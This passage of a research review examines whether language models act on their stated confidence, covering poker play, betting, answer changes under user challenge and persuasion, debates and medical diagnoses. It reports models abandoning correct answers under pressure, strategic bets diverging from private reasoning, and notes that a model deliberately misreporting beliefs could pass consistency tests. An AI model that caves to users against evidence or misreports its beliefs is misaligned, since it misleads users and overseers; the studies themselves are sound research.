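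Claude Haiku 4.5 played 150 hands this way and produced 1,928 readable decisions. A poker simulator estimated the true equity each time, and Haiku's figure was within 15 percentage points of it in 68.8% of cases. Wang also tested DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that reasons at length before answering, in the same way. Both models almost always did what they had just decided, with the action differing from the written decision only 0.7% of the time for Haiku and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

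However, the models' decisions didn't always follow from the numbers they had written. In 218 cases, or 11.3% of the total, Haiku estimated its equity reasonably and stated the rule correctly, but then chose a different action. In all but one of these cases, it was too passive and called, checked (passed without betting) or folded when the rule required a raise. In one hand, it wrote an equity of 42% and pot odds of 16.7%, restated the rule, and then called because its hand was only of "marginal strength". DeepSeek-Reasoner broke the rule in only 3.1% of its decisions.

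Wang interprets this as risk aversion, but his raising rule is only a rough heuristic. Pot odds show when calling beats folding, but not when raising beats calling, which depends on how opponents will respond. Haiku's call at 42% was profitable by its own numbers, with an expected gain of 0.42 × 50 − 0.58 × 10 = 15.2 chips if it cost 10 to call into a pot of 50. The rule is also extremely aggressive. A player who can check for free has pot odds of zero, so under the rule they should bet any hand with more than a 5% chance of winning. A sensible player would break the rule mostly by checking or calling when it tells them to bet or raise.

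Folding a hand with equity above the pot odds would be a much clearer mismatch, but Wang groups folds with calls and checks, so we can't tell how often this happened. Part of Haiku's passivity depended on the prompt. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the quality of its hand, violations fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

His study also shows that the gap is easy to overstate. Haiku's actions seemed to conflict with its decisions 26.4% of the time when software inferred those decisions from phrases in its free-form reasoning. But the software often mistook an option that Haiku had mentioned and rejected for its decision.

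That is a reason for caution about an earlier result from Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026). *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* describes a "knowing–doing gap", as when Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, reasoned that it should fold a weak hand and then raised. To measure the gap, they had GPT-4.1-mini score how consistent each model's reasoning was with its action, from 0 to 2, using 20 samples per model. Scores ran from 1.53 to 1.88, with the smallest model lowest. The models did not have to state a chance of winning, so the scores can't show whether they folded or called at the right odds.

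### Winning with the wrong belief

In one of Joshi's games, Flash-Lite gave a 70% probability that the Regent was on one square, 20% that it was on another, and none to a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the Regent, so the model won. A table of results would count this as a success, even though the model had believed the Regent was probably elsewhere.

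A model can also play well without much of a belief. In one version of the simplest game in Sobotka and colleagues' study, the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs. The probe was least accurate in this version at telling which type Llama faced, but Llama still chose the best action 94% of the time. The researchers suggest that it may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves.

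A model's default move may also happen to suit its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) estimated a model's beliefs from its written reasoning in repeated games where players cooperate or defect. In most of the games, accurate beliefs about the opponent went with better actions. Accurate beliefs mattered less when defecting was the best reply, because the model tended to defect when it was unsure. The model missed the gains from cooperating when it mistook an opponent that copies the other player's last move for one that always defects.

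Results depend on the strength of the opposition too. In Dai and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1-mini had the same consistency score, 1.87, in two forms of poker. Against four conventional poker programs, it won an average of 14.0 chips over 100 games in one form and lost 46.7 in the other. A model whose beliefs are as poor as Flash-Lite's were in the hidden-royal game might well win more often by ignoring them.

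## Does stated confidence predict when a model concedes?

To *concede* is to give up a position, a claim or a contest. A model can concede by folding a poker hand, changing its answer when a user objects, or accepting an opponent's argument. It should concede less often when it is more confident, but even a very confident model has reason to give way to a good enough objection.

Suppose a model has confidence *c* in an answer, and a user is *k* times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. By Bayes' rule, an objection divides the odds that the answer is right by *k*, so the new confidence *c*′ satisfies

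$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}$$

If *k* is 3, a confidence of 90% falls to 75%, and a confidence of 60% falls to 33%. The model should keep the answer it held at 90%, and should drop the one it held at 60% if another answer now looks more likely. A more reliable objector would lower both figures further without reversing their order. So when the challenge is the same, a consistent model should concede no more often when it is more confident. The test can't establish how often the model should concede, because that depends on how much it trusts the person objecting.

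### When a user says the answer is wrong

Pal and colleagues ran this test on the same seven models they had asked to bet. After each model answered a question, the user challenged the answer, for example by saying it was incorrect, and the researchers recorded whether the model kept its answer. They used four question sets: 479 problems about the output of a piece of code, 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA, 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and 1,000 school maths problems from GSM-Symbolic.

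They measured logit confidence, not stated confidence. They used the true-or-false method from their betting experiment, but applied it here to the model's own answer. For the three open models, they also sampled 100 new answers and counted how many agreed with the original.

The score is the rank correlation, over ten groups, between the model's confidence and how often it kept its answers. Their search experiment used the same measure, but with how often the model answered without searching. A score of +1 means the model kept its answers more often with every step up in confidence, and −1 means it kept them less often with every step. The table gives the scores for logit confidence.

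| Model | Code | SimpleQA | GPQA | GSM-Symbolic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.903 | 0.964 | 0.758 | 0.891 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 0.863 | 0.758 | 0.903 | 0.821 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.891 | 0.224 | 1.000 | 0.927 | 0.761 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.397 | 0.742 | 0.407 | 0.705 | 0.563 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.589 | 0.748 | −0.168 | 0.573 | 0.436 |
| Mistral Small | 0.345 | 0.806 | −0.467 | 1.000 | 0.421 |
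| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.164 | −0.891 | 0.224 | 0.988 | 0.039 |

With ten groups, a score is significant at the usual 5% level if it is about 0.65 or more in either direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's −0.168 on GPQA could easily be chance. Llama's −0.891 on SimpleQA is too far from zero to put down to chance, so Llama did give up its answers more often when this measure of confidence was higher.

The result may be due to how confidence was measured, though. When Pal and colleagues used agreement between samples, Llama scored +0.636 on the same questions. The model got only 9% of them right, and a small model's true-or-false verdicts may be a poor measure of its confidence when most of its answers are wrong.

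A model can also score high even when the effect is weak. If a model kept 50% of its least confident answers and 54.5% of its most confident ones, with the share rising by half a percentage point per group, it would score a perfect +1, but its confidence would be nearly useless for predicting whether it would concede. GPT-4o scored 0.821 on GSM-Symbolic but kept 99.2% of its right answers and 91.2% of its wrong ones, so there were few concessions to predict.

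Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded far more readily. It abandoned about three quarters of its right answers on SimpleQA, and on GPQA it kept 42.9% of its wrong answers but only 39.5% of its right ones. On average, every model kept right answers more often than wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest average gap, at 34 points, but much of that came from GSM-Symbolic, where it gave up all of its roughly 19 wrong answers.

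#### Prompts and steering

Pal and colleagues tried to make the three open models more consistent. One method was to add an instruction to stick to beliefs the model was confident in and be flexible about the rest. When confidence was measured by agreement between samples, this raised Llama's average score from 0.59 to 0.75 and Gemma's from 0.58 to 0.80, but lowered Mistral's from 0.69 to 0.66. Asking the model to add a percentage confidence to its answer worked better, with scores of 0.77 for Llama, 0.83 for Gemma and 0.82 for Mistral. When confidence was measured from logits, the results were mixed, and stating a percentage lowered the scores of both Llama and Gemma.

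Some of this improvement may have nothing to do with confidence. A third instruction, which didn't mention confidence, told models to answer briefly without working through the problem. It worked as well as the others, raising Gemma's average to 0.82. Under every instruction, most of Gemma's gain came from GPQA, where its score rose from 0.12 to at least 0.93. The low starting score may therefore have been caused by the wording of the original prompt.

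They also tried activation steering, the method Kumaran and colleagues used to shift abstention. The steering direction ran from answers the model had changed to answers it had kept. On GPQA, steering raised Mistral's score from −0.467 to 0.455 and Llama's from 0.224 to 0.564, but none of these four scores is significant on its own. It's unclear why the method should help, since pushing a model to hold firm on every question would mainly change how often it concedes, not which answers it gives up. The 2026 version of the paper has the same scores for the main experiment but omits the steering.

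### Confidence under persuasion

Stated confidence predicted conceding in a study of persuasion. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested GPT-4o-mini and five open models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech. GPT-4o wrote messages arguing for the wrong answer, and each model received up to four in a row. After each message, the researchers asked the question again and allowed only a yes or a no, so a model could not pass by rejecting the argument in words while changing its answer.

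*Robustness* measures a model's resistance. It is 100% minus the share of questions where the model began with the right answer and had switched to the wrong one by the fourth message. GPT-4o-mini averaged 71.7% and Llama 3.2 3B averaged 3.5%. Larger models were not always more robust. Qwen 2.5 scored 49.3% with 7 billion parameters and 32.5% with 72 billion.

In a second round of tests, the models gave a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. When a model kept its answer through all the messages, its scores stayed high. Answers that later changed tended to start with lower scores, which fell from message to message before the model conceded. A consistent model would show this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show how well a single score would predict a concession. Answers that later changed still started at an average of 4.2 out of 5, so low starting scores can't have been common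 among them. This is partly because Huang and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% logit confidence.

Asking for the score also lowered robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. That count alone is weak evidence of a general effect, because 18 coin flips would give 12 or more heads about 12% of the time. The difference between models is clearer. Robustness fell by an average of 18.7 points for GPT-4o-mini and fell under every condition for the larger Qwen model, but it rose for Llama 3.2 3B and, on two of the three question sets, for Mistral 7B. Llama and Mistral had both conceded very easily on those questions when they weren't asked for their confidence.

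This is compatible with Pal and colleagues' finding that stating a percentage made concessions more consistent, at least by one measure, because the two studies measured different things. A model that starts to abandon nearly all its doubtful answers but keeps its confident ones becomes both less robust and more consistent. Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a number may bring out doubts the model would otherwise not express, which would fit both results. They also suggest that producing the number may simply interfere with holding a position.

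### Reasons to concede other than doubt

A model may concede because it defers to users, regardless of its confidence in its answer. Pal and colleagues challenged right and wrong answers alike, without giving any argument or evidence. The models weren't told this, so some deference was reasonable. But how much they deferred depended on the wording, and the wording that made one model concede least could be among those that made another concede most. On GPQA, Gemma kept 86.8% of its right answers when the user asked it to reconsider, and 33.1% when the user said the answer was incorrect. Mistral kept only 22.0% when asked to reconsider, but 63.0% when the user asked whether it was sure.

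In the persuasion study, robustness also shifted with changes that gave the models no better reason to doubt a particular answer. The effects of politeness and authority were again uneven. When GPT-4o reworded its messages more politely, GPT-4o-mini's robustness on the medical questions fell from 42.9% to 32.4%, but Llama 3.2 3B's robustness on general facts rose from 4.3% to 23.5%. Presenting the messages as coming from a supervisor made Llama 3.3 70B less robust on general facts (45.3% to 31.6%) but made Mistral 7B more robust (8.9% to 27.4%). A system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation) that described GPT-4o-mini as having low self-esteem lowered its robustness by 19.2 points on average.

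High stated confidence does not always predict that a model will keep its answer, because new evidence can give it good reason to concede. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect and could change their answers. In 577 cases, the first model gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence, and the debate then corrected it.

Both models in *CRAwDAD* also conceded more often when their opponent was more confident. The opponent may have had better arguments when it was confident, or the model may have been responding to the number itself, in which case an opponent could win concessions by overstating its confidence. Models that defended their answers did not become less confident after hearing the criticism. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found similar persistence in debates between agents of the same kind. Their second-round confidence correlated at 0.69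 with their first-round confidence, but only at 0.10 with whether they were right.

Finally, a model may hold its position because someone told it to. Huang and colleagues added an instruction to maintain correct answers in the face of persuasive arguments, and tested it on questions where models had previously given way under at least one condition. GPT-4o-mini's robustness rose from 60.1% to 95.0% and Mistral 7B's from 35.7% to 72.1%, but the smaller Qwen model's barely changed (39.2% to 41.8%). Training GPT-4o-mini on examples of resisting persuasion raised its robustness to 98.6%. Every message in these tests supported a false answer, so a model that never conceded would have got a perfect score. The tests therefore can't show whether the instruction or the training would also stop a model from accepting a valid correction.

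### Debaters who could not concede

In an earlier experiment, models stated high chances of winning debates but could not act on them. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The debates covered six policy motions, such as whether G20 countries should join a single carbon market. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model stated its chance of winning as a private bet from 0 to 100 and explained its reasoning.

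Models also debated copies of themselves in three versions of the experiment, with 60 debates in each. The table shows the average bets after the first and last speeches, and how often both sides ended with bets above 50 or above 75.

| Version | First bet | Last bet | Both above 50 | Both above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 100% | 61.7% |
| Copies, told they were equally able | 64.1 | 75.2 | 95.0% | 35.0% |
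| Copies, told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 61.7% | 0% |
| Copies, bets shown to both sides | 63.5 | 74.2 | 93.3% | 33.3% |

Exactly one side wins each debate, so well-calibrated bets would average 50 across all the debaters, even if opponents had different information. In debates between different models, the last bets averaged 83.3. Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have such high chances of winning. That is too strong for any one debate, because each model bet before seeing its opponent's latest speech, so the two had different information.

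This is *mutual optimism*, where two opponents' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%, and it could make a dispute harder to settle. But the debaters had to give all three speeches and could not resign, accept a draw or offer a compromise, so even a model that privately gave itself a 20% chance would have kept debating. Their optimism is therefore not a mismatch between confidence and choice.

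The format may also have inflated the bets. In its rebuttal, the model had to explain why its side would win, and in its final speech, why any lost arguments didn't undermine its case. It bet right after writing these speeches. When Prasad and Nguyen told models debating copies of themselves to also consider why the opponent might win, bets rose by only 3 points over the debate, compared with 11 without that instruction.

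The study can't show whether the more confident debater usually won, because its verdicts were unreliable. A jury of six AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates between different models, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of them. The experiments ran from February to May 2025, and no replication with 2026 models seems to have been published.

#### Private and public bets

A bet is also an imperfect measure of how likely a model thinks it is to win. Prasad and Nguyen describe a game where each side starts with 100 tokens, the winner receives both bets, and the loser forfeits its own. If the winner only gets back its own bet plus the opponent's, a larger bet can only increase a side's losses, so the best bet is zero. If the winner also earns an amount equal to its own bet, the best bet is 100 whenever the chance of winning is above 50%. Neither rule gives a side reason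 to bet its actual chance of winning. One model reasoned that its copy would surely bet high, so it should bet the maximum to collect the largest payout. Most models probably did treat the bet as a probability, since first bets averaged exactly 50 when the prompt said the chance of winning was 50%.

Prasad and Nguyen had Gemini 2.0 Flash check whether each bet matched the model's private reasoning. Among copies told only that they were equally able, 86.1% of bets matched when they were private and 86.2% when both sides could see them. The paper emphasises the cases where the reasoning contained an explicit number, in which mismatches were more common with public bets (20.4%) than with private ones (17.6%). Prasad and Nguyen take this as a sign of strategic betting, but with fewer than 200 such cases in each version, a three-point difference could easily be chance.

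It's also uncertain whether making bets public changed their size, because the main text and the appendix differ on what the public bettors were told. According to the main text, they knew only that they faced an equally able copy. Their bets should then be compared with the private bets in the second row of the table, where the average first bet was almost the same (64.1, compared with 63.5 in public). But the prompt printed in the appendix also gives their chance as exactly 50%. If the researchers used that prompt, the right comparison is with the third row, where private bets averaged 50, compared with 63.5 in public.

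## Are these real inconsistencies, and do stronger models show fewer of them?

Suppose a model gives an even-money bet a 70% chance of winning but turns it down. At that probability, accepting would earn an average of 40 cents per dollar bet.

A single refusal to bet fits two explanations equally well. The stated 70% may misreport the model's belief. If the model acts on a belief of 40%, the bet loses 20 cents on average, so declining is right. Or the model may believe the 70% but dislike losing. If it gives a lost dollar 3.5 times the weight of a gained one, the bet is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3.5 = −0.35 to it, so declining is also right.

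### What more bets can show

An experimenter could offer better odds. Write *g* for the dollars won per dollar risked, *p* for the belief the model acts on, and *ℓ* for the weight it gives to a lost dollar. The model accepts when *pg* is more than (1 − *p*)*ℓ*, which rearranges to

$$g > \ell\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

A model that acts on a probability of 40% and weighs gains and losses equally accepts once *g* passes 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. So does a model that acts on 70% and weighs losses 3.5 times as heavily as gains, because 3.5 × 0.3/0.7 is also 1.5. Varying the stakes on a single case therefore shows whether the model responds to stakes and where it switches, but not whether the probability or the weight on losses explains that switch point.

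Adding cases doesn't always help either. Suppose the model gives another bet a 90% chance. If it believes that and has a loss weight of 3.5, it accepts once *g* passes 0.39. If instead it always overstates the odds by a factor of 3.5, its stated 90% (odds of 9 to 1) corresponds to a belief of 72%, and it again accepts once *g* passes 0.39. However many bets we observe, we can't distinguish this uniform distortion from loss aversion. This hardly matters for predicting behaviour, because the same correction to the stated number works under both explanations.

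A model's choices can reveal an uneven distortion. Suppose the model says 70% about 100 different bets, but acts on a belief of 40% in half of them and 80% in the rest. At even money, it will decline the first half and accept the second. If those beliefs contain any real information, the accepted bets will win more often than the declined ones. A loss-averse model that believed 70% every time would have no reason to treat the bets differently. So if accepted bets win more often than declined bets with the same stated probability, the model is acting on information that its stated probability leaves out, and dislike of risk can't explain the difference.

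### How averse to risk are models?

Researchers can also measure a model's attitude to risk directly by stating the probabilities in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to estimate them. Loss aversion alone justifies refusing an even-money bet with a 70% chance of winning only if losses weigh more than about 2.3 times as much as gains (0.7/0.3). *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated loss weights between 0.88 and 1.59, compared with a standard estimate of 2.25 for people. At 1.59, a model should accept an even-money bet whenever its chance of winning is above 61%.

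The same study found a clearer preference for safety when a gamble and a sure payment had equal expected value. Most models took the gamble in only 11% to 38% of these trials. This is compatible with very slight risk aversion, since even a slight preference for safety can decide a tie.

Risk attitudes also differ by type of model. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 models choose between pairs of options, such as a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing, and compared their choices with those of an agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlation with that agent's choices was between 0.86 and 1 for three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1. The conversational models also changed their choices when the researchers swapped the order of the options or described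 gains as losses, while the reasoning models mostly did not. The study used only three basic pairs of options, so it covers a narrow range of gambles.

Some of the contrast remained when Ge and colleagues replaced the printed probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, but the conversational models moved much further from the best choices. Most of the experiments in earlier sections also require the model to estimate the chance itself, so a bad choice may come from its estimate or from its attitude to risk.

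Fitted measures of risk aversion need caution because they can depend on which model is fitted. Ge and colleagues fit two versions of prospect theory, a model of how people distort probabilities and weigh losses, to the same human choices. The risk-preference parameter, where 1 means neutral and values near 0 mean extreme aversion, was 0.87 in one version and 0.04 in the other, although both fit the data about equally well.

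A risk attitude measured in one setting may not carry over to another. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that prospect theory often predicted models' choices, but the language of the scenario explained much of the variation in how much risk they took. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, estimated that two older models were more risk averse than the people they were meant to imitate. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that most models, shown the same situation repeatedly, reported similar beliefs and made the same or neighbouring choices. That is evidence of stability, but a model could repeat its choice without basing it on the belief it reports.

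Risk aversion may still explain why a model is too cautious, as in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, but it can't explain recklessness. In RiskEval, GPT-5-nano stated 51% confidence on average and still answered most questions. At that confidence, answering at a penalty of 100 would be justified only if a lost point counted about a hundredth as much as a gained one. Risk aversion also can't explain bets against the model's own forecast, because a dislike of losses can reduce a bet to zero but can't make the opposite bet attractive.

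### Two conditions that assume no preferences

Yamin and colleagues compare cases with the same stated probability in one of their two tests. They derive both tests from an agent that chooses sensibly but not perfectly. Let *p* be its belief that a patient is ill and *q* the list of probabilities with which it takes each action. The agent picks *q* to maximise

$$\sum_a q_a\,\mathbb{E}_p[u(a,\theta)] - C(q)$$

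Here *θ* is the patient's true state and *u* is the value the agent places on taking action *a* in that state. The cost *C* allows for noise and habit. For example, one choice of *C* makes the agent prefer to stay close to a default policy.

The patient's details enter this formula only through *p*, so two patients with the same *p* must get the same action probabilities, whatever *u* and *C* are. The choice must therefore add no information about the outcome beyond the stated belief. Yamin and colleagues prove that this condition also holds for an agent that weights losses more heavily than gains and distorts probabilities as prospect theory describes, since its action probabilities are still the same whenever *p* is the same.

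The other condition is that choices shift in one direction as the belief rises, towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. The researchers don't need to know which actions those are, because they sort the stated beliefs into five groups and check whether any set of values would make the model's choices move in the same direction from each group to the next. A model fails only if no such values exist.

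Together, the conditions are all anyone can test from stated beliefs and choices without assuming a utility function. A capable model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could still pass.

#### Four medical settings

The tests covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the others from probability models built by a pediatrician. Each setting had 200 cases, and each case was repeated five times. In one conversation the model gave a probability, and in another it diagnosed the condition as present or absent, or deferred.

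In all 16 combinations of model and setting, the model's choice contained information about the patient that its stated probability lacked. To measure how much, the researchers trained one program to predict the diagnosis from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the choice. The table shows how much adding the choice reduced the squared prediction error.

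| Model | Average reduction over four settings | 95% interval | Reduction for heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1 to 24.3% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2 to 13.5% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8 to 15.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3 to 8.5% | 9.9% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair as an average, but the results vary widely by setting. About half of Llama's total came from diabetes, where the reduction was about 30%. On heart disease, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 both did worse than Llama. The intervals in the table also overlap, so they don't establish a ranking.

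Most models met the condition on direction. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices moved clearly the right way with every step up in stated belief, and in six more the data were consistent with some flat steps. The only clear reversal was a small one, by Llama on childhood fever. Llama did slightly better on this measure on average than GPT-5, so the stronger models did better only on the information test.

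Noise in the reports may explain some of the missing information. When a model gave a probability for the same patient several times, its answers had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model really puts one patient at 40% and another at 60%, but reports 50% for both because of noise. If it diagnoses only the second patient as ill, its choices will predict illness better than its reports, even without any deliberate misreporting. Rescaling the reports to match outcomes can't separate the two patients, and the violations remained when Yamin and colleagues tried it.

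The tests also can't catch a model that makes the same choice every time, which matters for RiskEval. Such a model's choices carry no information, so it can't fail the information test, and they never change, so they can't change in the wrong direction. GPT-5-nano, which answered almost every question at a penalty of 100, would pass both tests. The diagnosis prompts gave no costs for a wrong diagnosis, so the results can't show whether the models would respond to such costs.

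### One belief, sixteen questions

Smolin and Wilder made the stakes explicit and dealt with noise by asking many questions about each case. Their nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, released in 2026, and included Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek V3.2 and the open model GLM-5.

Each of the three domains had 500 cases. In the medical domain, the model read a patient's profile and decided whether to screen for chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it read the transcript of a Werewolf game between other models and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the scientific domain, it read the materials from a survey experiment and judged which of two versions would produce the higher average response.

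The model received 16 separate prompts for each case. In three, it had to state how likely the event was, once as a number, once as a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as a choice among five ranges. In another, it had to make a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve were the matching instructions, error costs and bets for thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. Every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering.

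The analysis then ran in four steps.

1. On about two thirds of the cases, the researchers fit a response curve for each prompt, all depending on a single hidden belief per case. They treated the stated number as a noisy reading of that belief, so the belief is on the same scale as the model's own reports.
2. For each of about 100 new cases, they inferred the belief from some of the model's answers, such as the three about likelihood.
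3. They used the inferred belief to predict the model's other answers, such as the 13 decisions, without looking at them.
4. They repeated the test using only the single stated probability to infer the belief.

For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where chance is 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Giving each case two hidden numbers or using more flexible curves didn't improve the predictions, so one number seems to capture as much as a richer model could.

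Smolin and Wilder also tried predicting decisions in a framing or domain they had left out when fitting the curves. This worked well for the strongest models, even when both the framing and the domain were new, but much less well for weaker models. Someone who knew how a weak model responds to bets would still know little about how it responds to error costs.

#### How much does one stated probability tell us?

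For the best models, the single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the other answers. This figure compares how far each predictor rises above chance, and is not the share of choices that matched the stated number. For example, if the inferred belief ranked 90% of pairs correctly, which is 40 points above chance, the stated probability alone would have to rank more than 86% correctly.

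This is strong evidence that what a good model says about a case carries most of the information behind its decisions. The test is also fairer than comparing one statement with one choice, because a single noisy answer can't determine the result. Once the belief was averaged over all 16 answers, the capable models' choices added little information about the true outcome, which suggests that noise accounts for some of the violations in the medical study. However, that belief was inferred partly from the same decisions, which makes the test easier to pass and the comparison inexact.

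A model can rank cases correctly and still switch actions at the wrong level of belief, so the researchers also compared each model's switching point with the threshold implied by the prompt.

#### Framing effects

Of the three models, GPT-5.6 Terra had thresholds closest to the instructed ones, and the prompt's wording changed them little. Qwen3 32B was further off and Gemma 3 4B was furthest, and the thresholds of both shifted with the wording. Models often acted only at a higher degree of belief when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

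Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make caution about bets rational, and their three framings can help check this. Suppose a model gives losses twice the weight of gains. On the four bets, it should switch at 50%, 33.3%, 18.2% and 9.5% instead of the neutral thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. If it is simply told to act above 33.3%, the loss weight doesn't apply. In the error-cost version, both mistakes are losses, so doubling the weight of each leaves the threshold unchanged. Loss aversion therefore predicts a shift only in the bets. If a model's thresholds also differ between instructions and error costs, it is responding to the wording or miscalculating.

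A consistent shift need not make a model's choices hard to predict. If a model always waits until it is 50% confident to take a bet that calls for 33%, someone who has watched it choose can correct for the difference. But the weak models' results on new framings suggest that a correction learned with one wording may fail with another.

### How far do these results carry?

Each decision in this study is a single choice. The model never sees the result, loses money it needs later, or finds out partway through that the task is harder than it looked. The beliefs are about patients, players and survey respondents, not the model's own chance of success, so a model could report faithfully on the risk of kidney disease and still be poor at acting on doubts about its own answer.

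The study also has no opponent who responds to the model's vote or tries to exploit its beliefs. The Werewolf transcripts come from real games, but the model is asked to analyze them as an outsider and warned that the question may not be about the next move.

The thresholds are all at or below one third, so the model should act even on fairly weak evidence. In RiskEval, the clearest failures came when the model needed at least 91% confidence to act. A bias towards acting does much less harm at a threshold of 5%, because acting is then a mistake only when the model gives a probability below 5%. The low thresholds are a reasonable test in the kidney domain, where about 18% of the test patients had the disease, but less so in Werewolf, where about 48% of the players in question were werewolves.

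Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested a wider range, from 9.1% to 90.9%, on six small models with up to 12 billion parameters. They drew 200 cases from 20 datasets on topics such as student dropout and equipment failure. They first asked for a probability without mentioning payoffs. Then, in a fresh conversation, they gave the same evidence with costs, worded in eight equivalent ways, and asked for both a probability and a decision.

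When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated in the same short reply. Deciding by coin flip would contradict it half the time. Since both came from one reply, the contradictions can't come from comparing two conversations. Risk aversion could in principle explain them, but the study scored every choice against the stated costs and didn't estimate the models' attitudes to risk.

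The models also stated different probabilities when the prompt included payoffs, even though the evidence was identical. Without written reasoning, the shift was roughly 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for random variation. This makes it harder to say which stated probability a choice should match. If a model says 70% without the payoffs and 50% with them, then declines to act when the threshold for acting is 60%, its choice is consistent with the 50% but not the 70%.

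### Is there a trend with capability?

Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence for a trend, because they tested nine models of very different strength with the same prompts in three domains. Models that scored higher on a general capability index were generally more predictable, and a single stated probability recovered a larger share of their performance. Some of the weak models' trouble may come from difficulty following formats. Llama 3.1 70B gave readable answers to all 16 prompts in only 63% of its Werewolf cases, and the researchers dropped the rest.

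The effect of capability also depends on whether models reason before answering. In the small-model study, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues found that larger size barely reduced contradictions when models answered directly. When the models were told to work through the payoffs, the largest Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models contradicted themselves 5% to 8% of the time, while the smaller models erred on 15% to 50% of items.

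Ge and colleagues' comparisons of related models support the same conclusion. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 trained in mathematics chose much more like a payoff maximiser than the conversational version of the same size. Larger models generally did better too, but a small reasoning model could outperform a large conversational one. Training to reason therefore seems to matter at least as much as size for gambles whose odds are given.

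Other results fit the trend less well. In the medical study, GPT-5 differed little between high and minimal reasoning. In RiskEval, models that reasoned at length still failed to abstain. One of the models RiskEval tested, DeepSeek V3.2, was also in Smolin and Wilder's test. In Barkan and colleagues' contracts, more capable models were not reliably better at learning when to decline. The trend is therefore well supported for single decisions about outside events when the model can reason, but uncertain for decisions about the model's own work.

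### Comparing the designs

The table shows how the main studies differ. "Context" shows whether the model gave its confidence and made its choice in the same conversation.

| Study | Context | Extra information when choosing | Attitude to risk | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, RiskEval | same reply | none | assumed neutral | ten cheaper commercial or open models, up to late 2025 |
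| Kumaran and colleagues, abstaining | separate | option to abstain, sometimes a threshold | none assumed, cut-off fitted | GPT-4o and three open models |
| Pal and colleagues, bets | separate | market price | set by the prompt | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and small open models |
| Barkan and colleagues, contracts | same reply | none | fitted from choices | several families, up to late 2025 |
| Kanaan and colleagues, *Beyond Belief* | same conversation | user's request to act | no payoffs given | five models, including Gemini-3.6-Flash |
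| Yamin and colleagues, diagnoses | separate | none | none assumed | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout |
| Smolin and Wilder | separate | threshold, costs or bet | threshold fitted, then compared with neutral | nine, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues | both | costs | assumed neutral | six small models from 2026 |

A model's stated confidence and its choice may be more likely to agree when they share a context, but a shared context is neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement. Models contradicted themselves within one reply in RiskEval and in the small-model study, while strong models were consistent across 16 separate prompts in Smolin and Wilder's study.

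The betting results conflict partly because Pal and colleagues' prompt included the crowd's estimate, which gave the model a reason to change its mind when it chose its bet. Smolin and Wilder's prompt gave odds but didn't present them as anyone else's forecast. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models are also much newer than GPT-4o, which did badly in Pal and colleagues' experiment.

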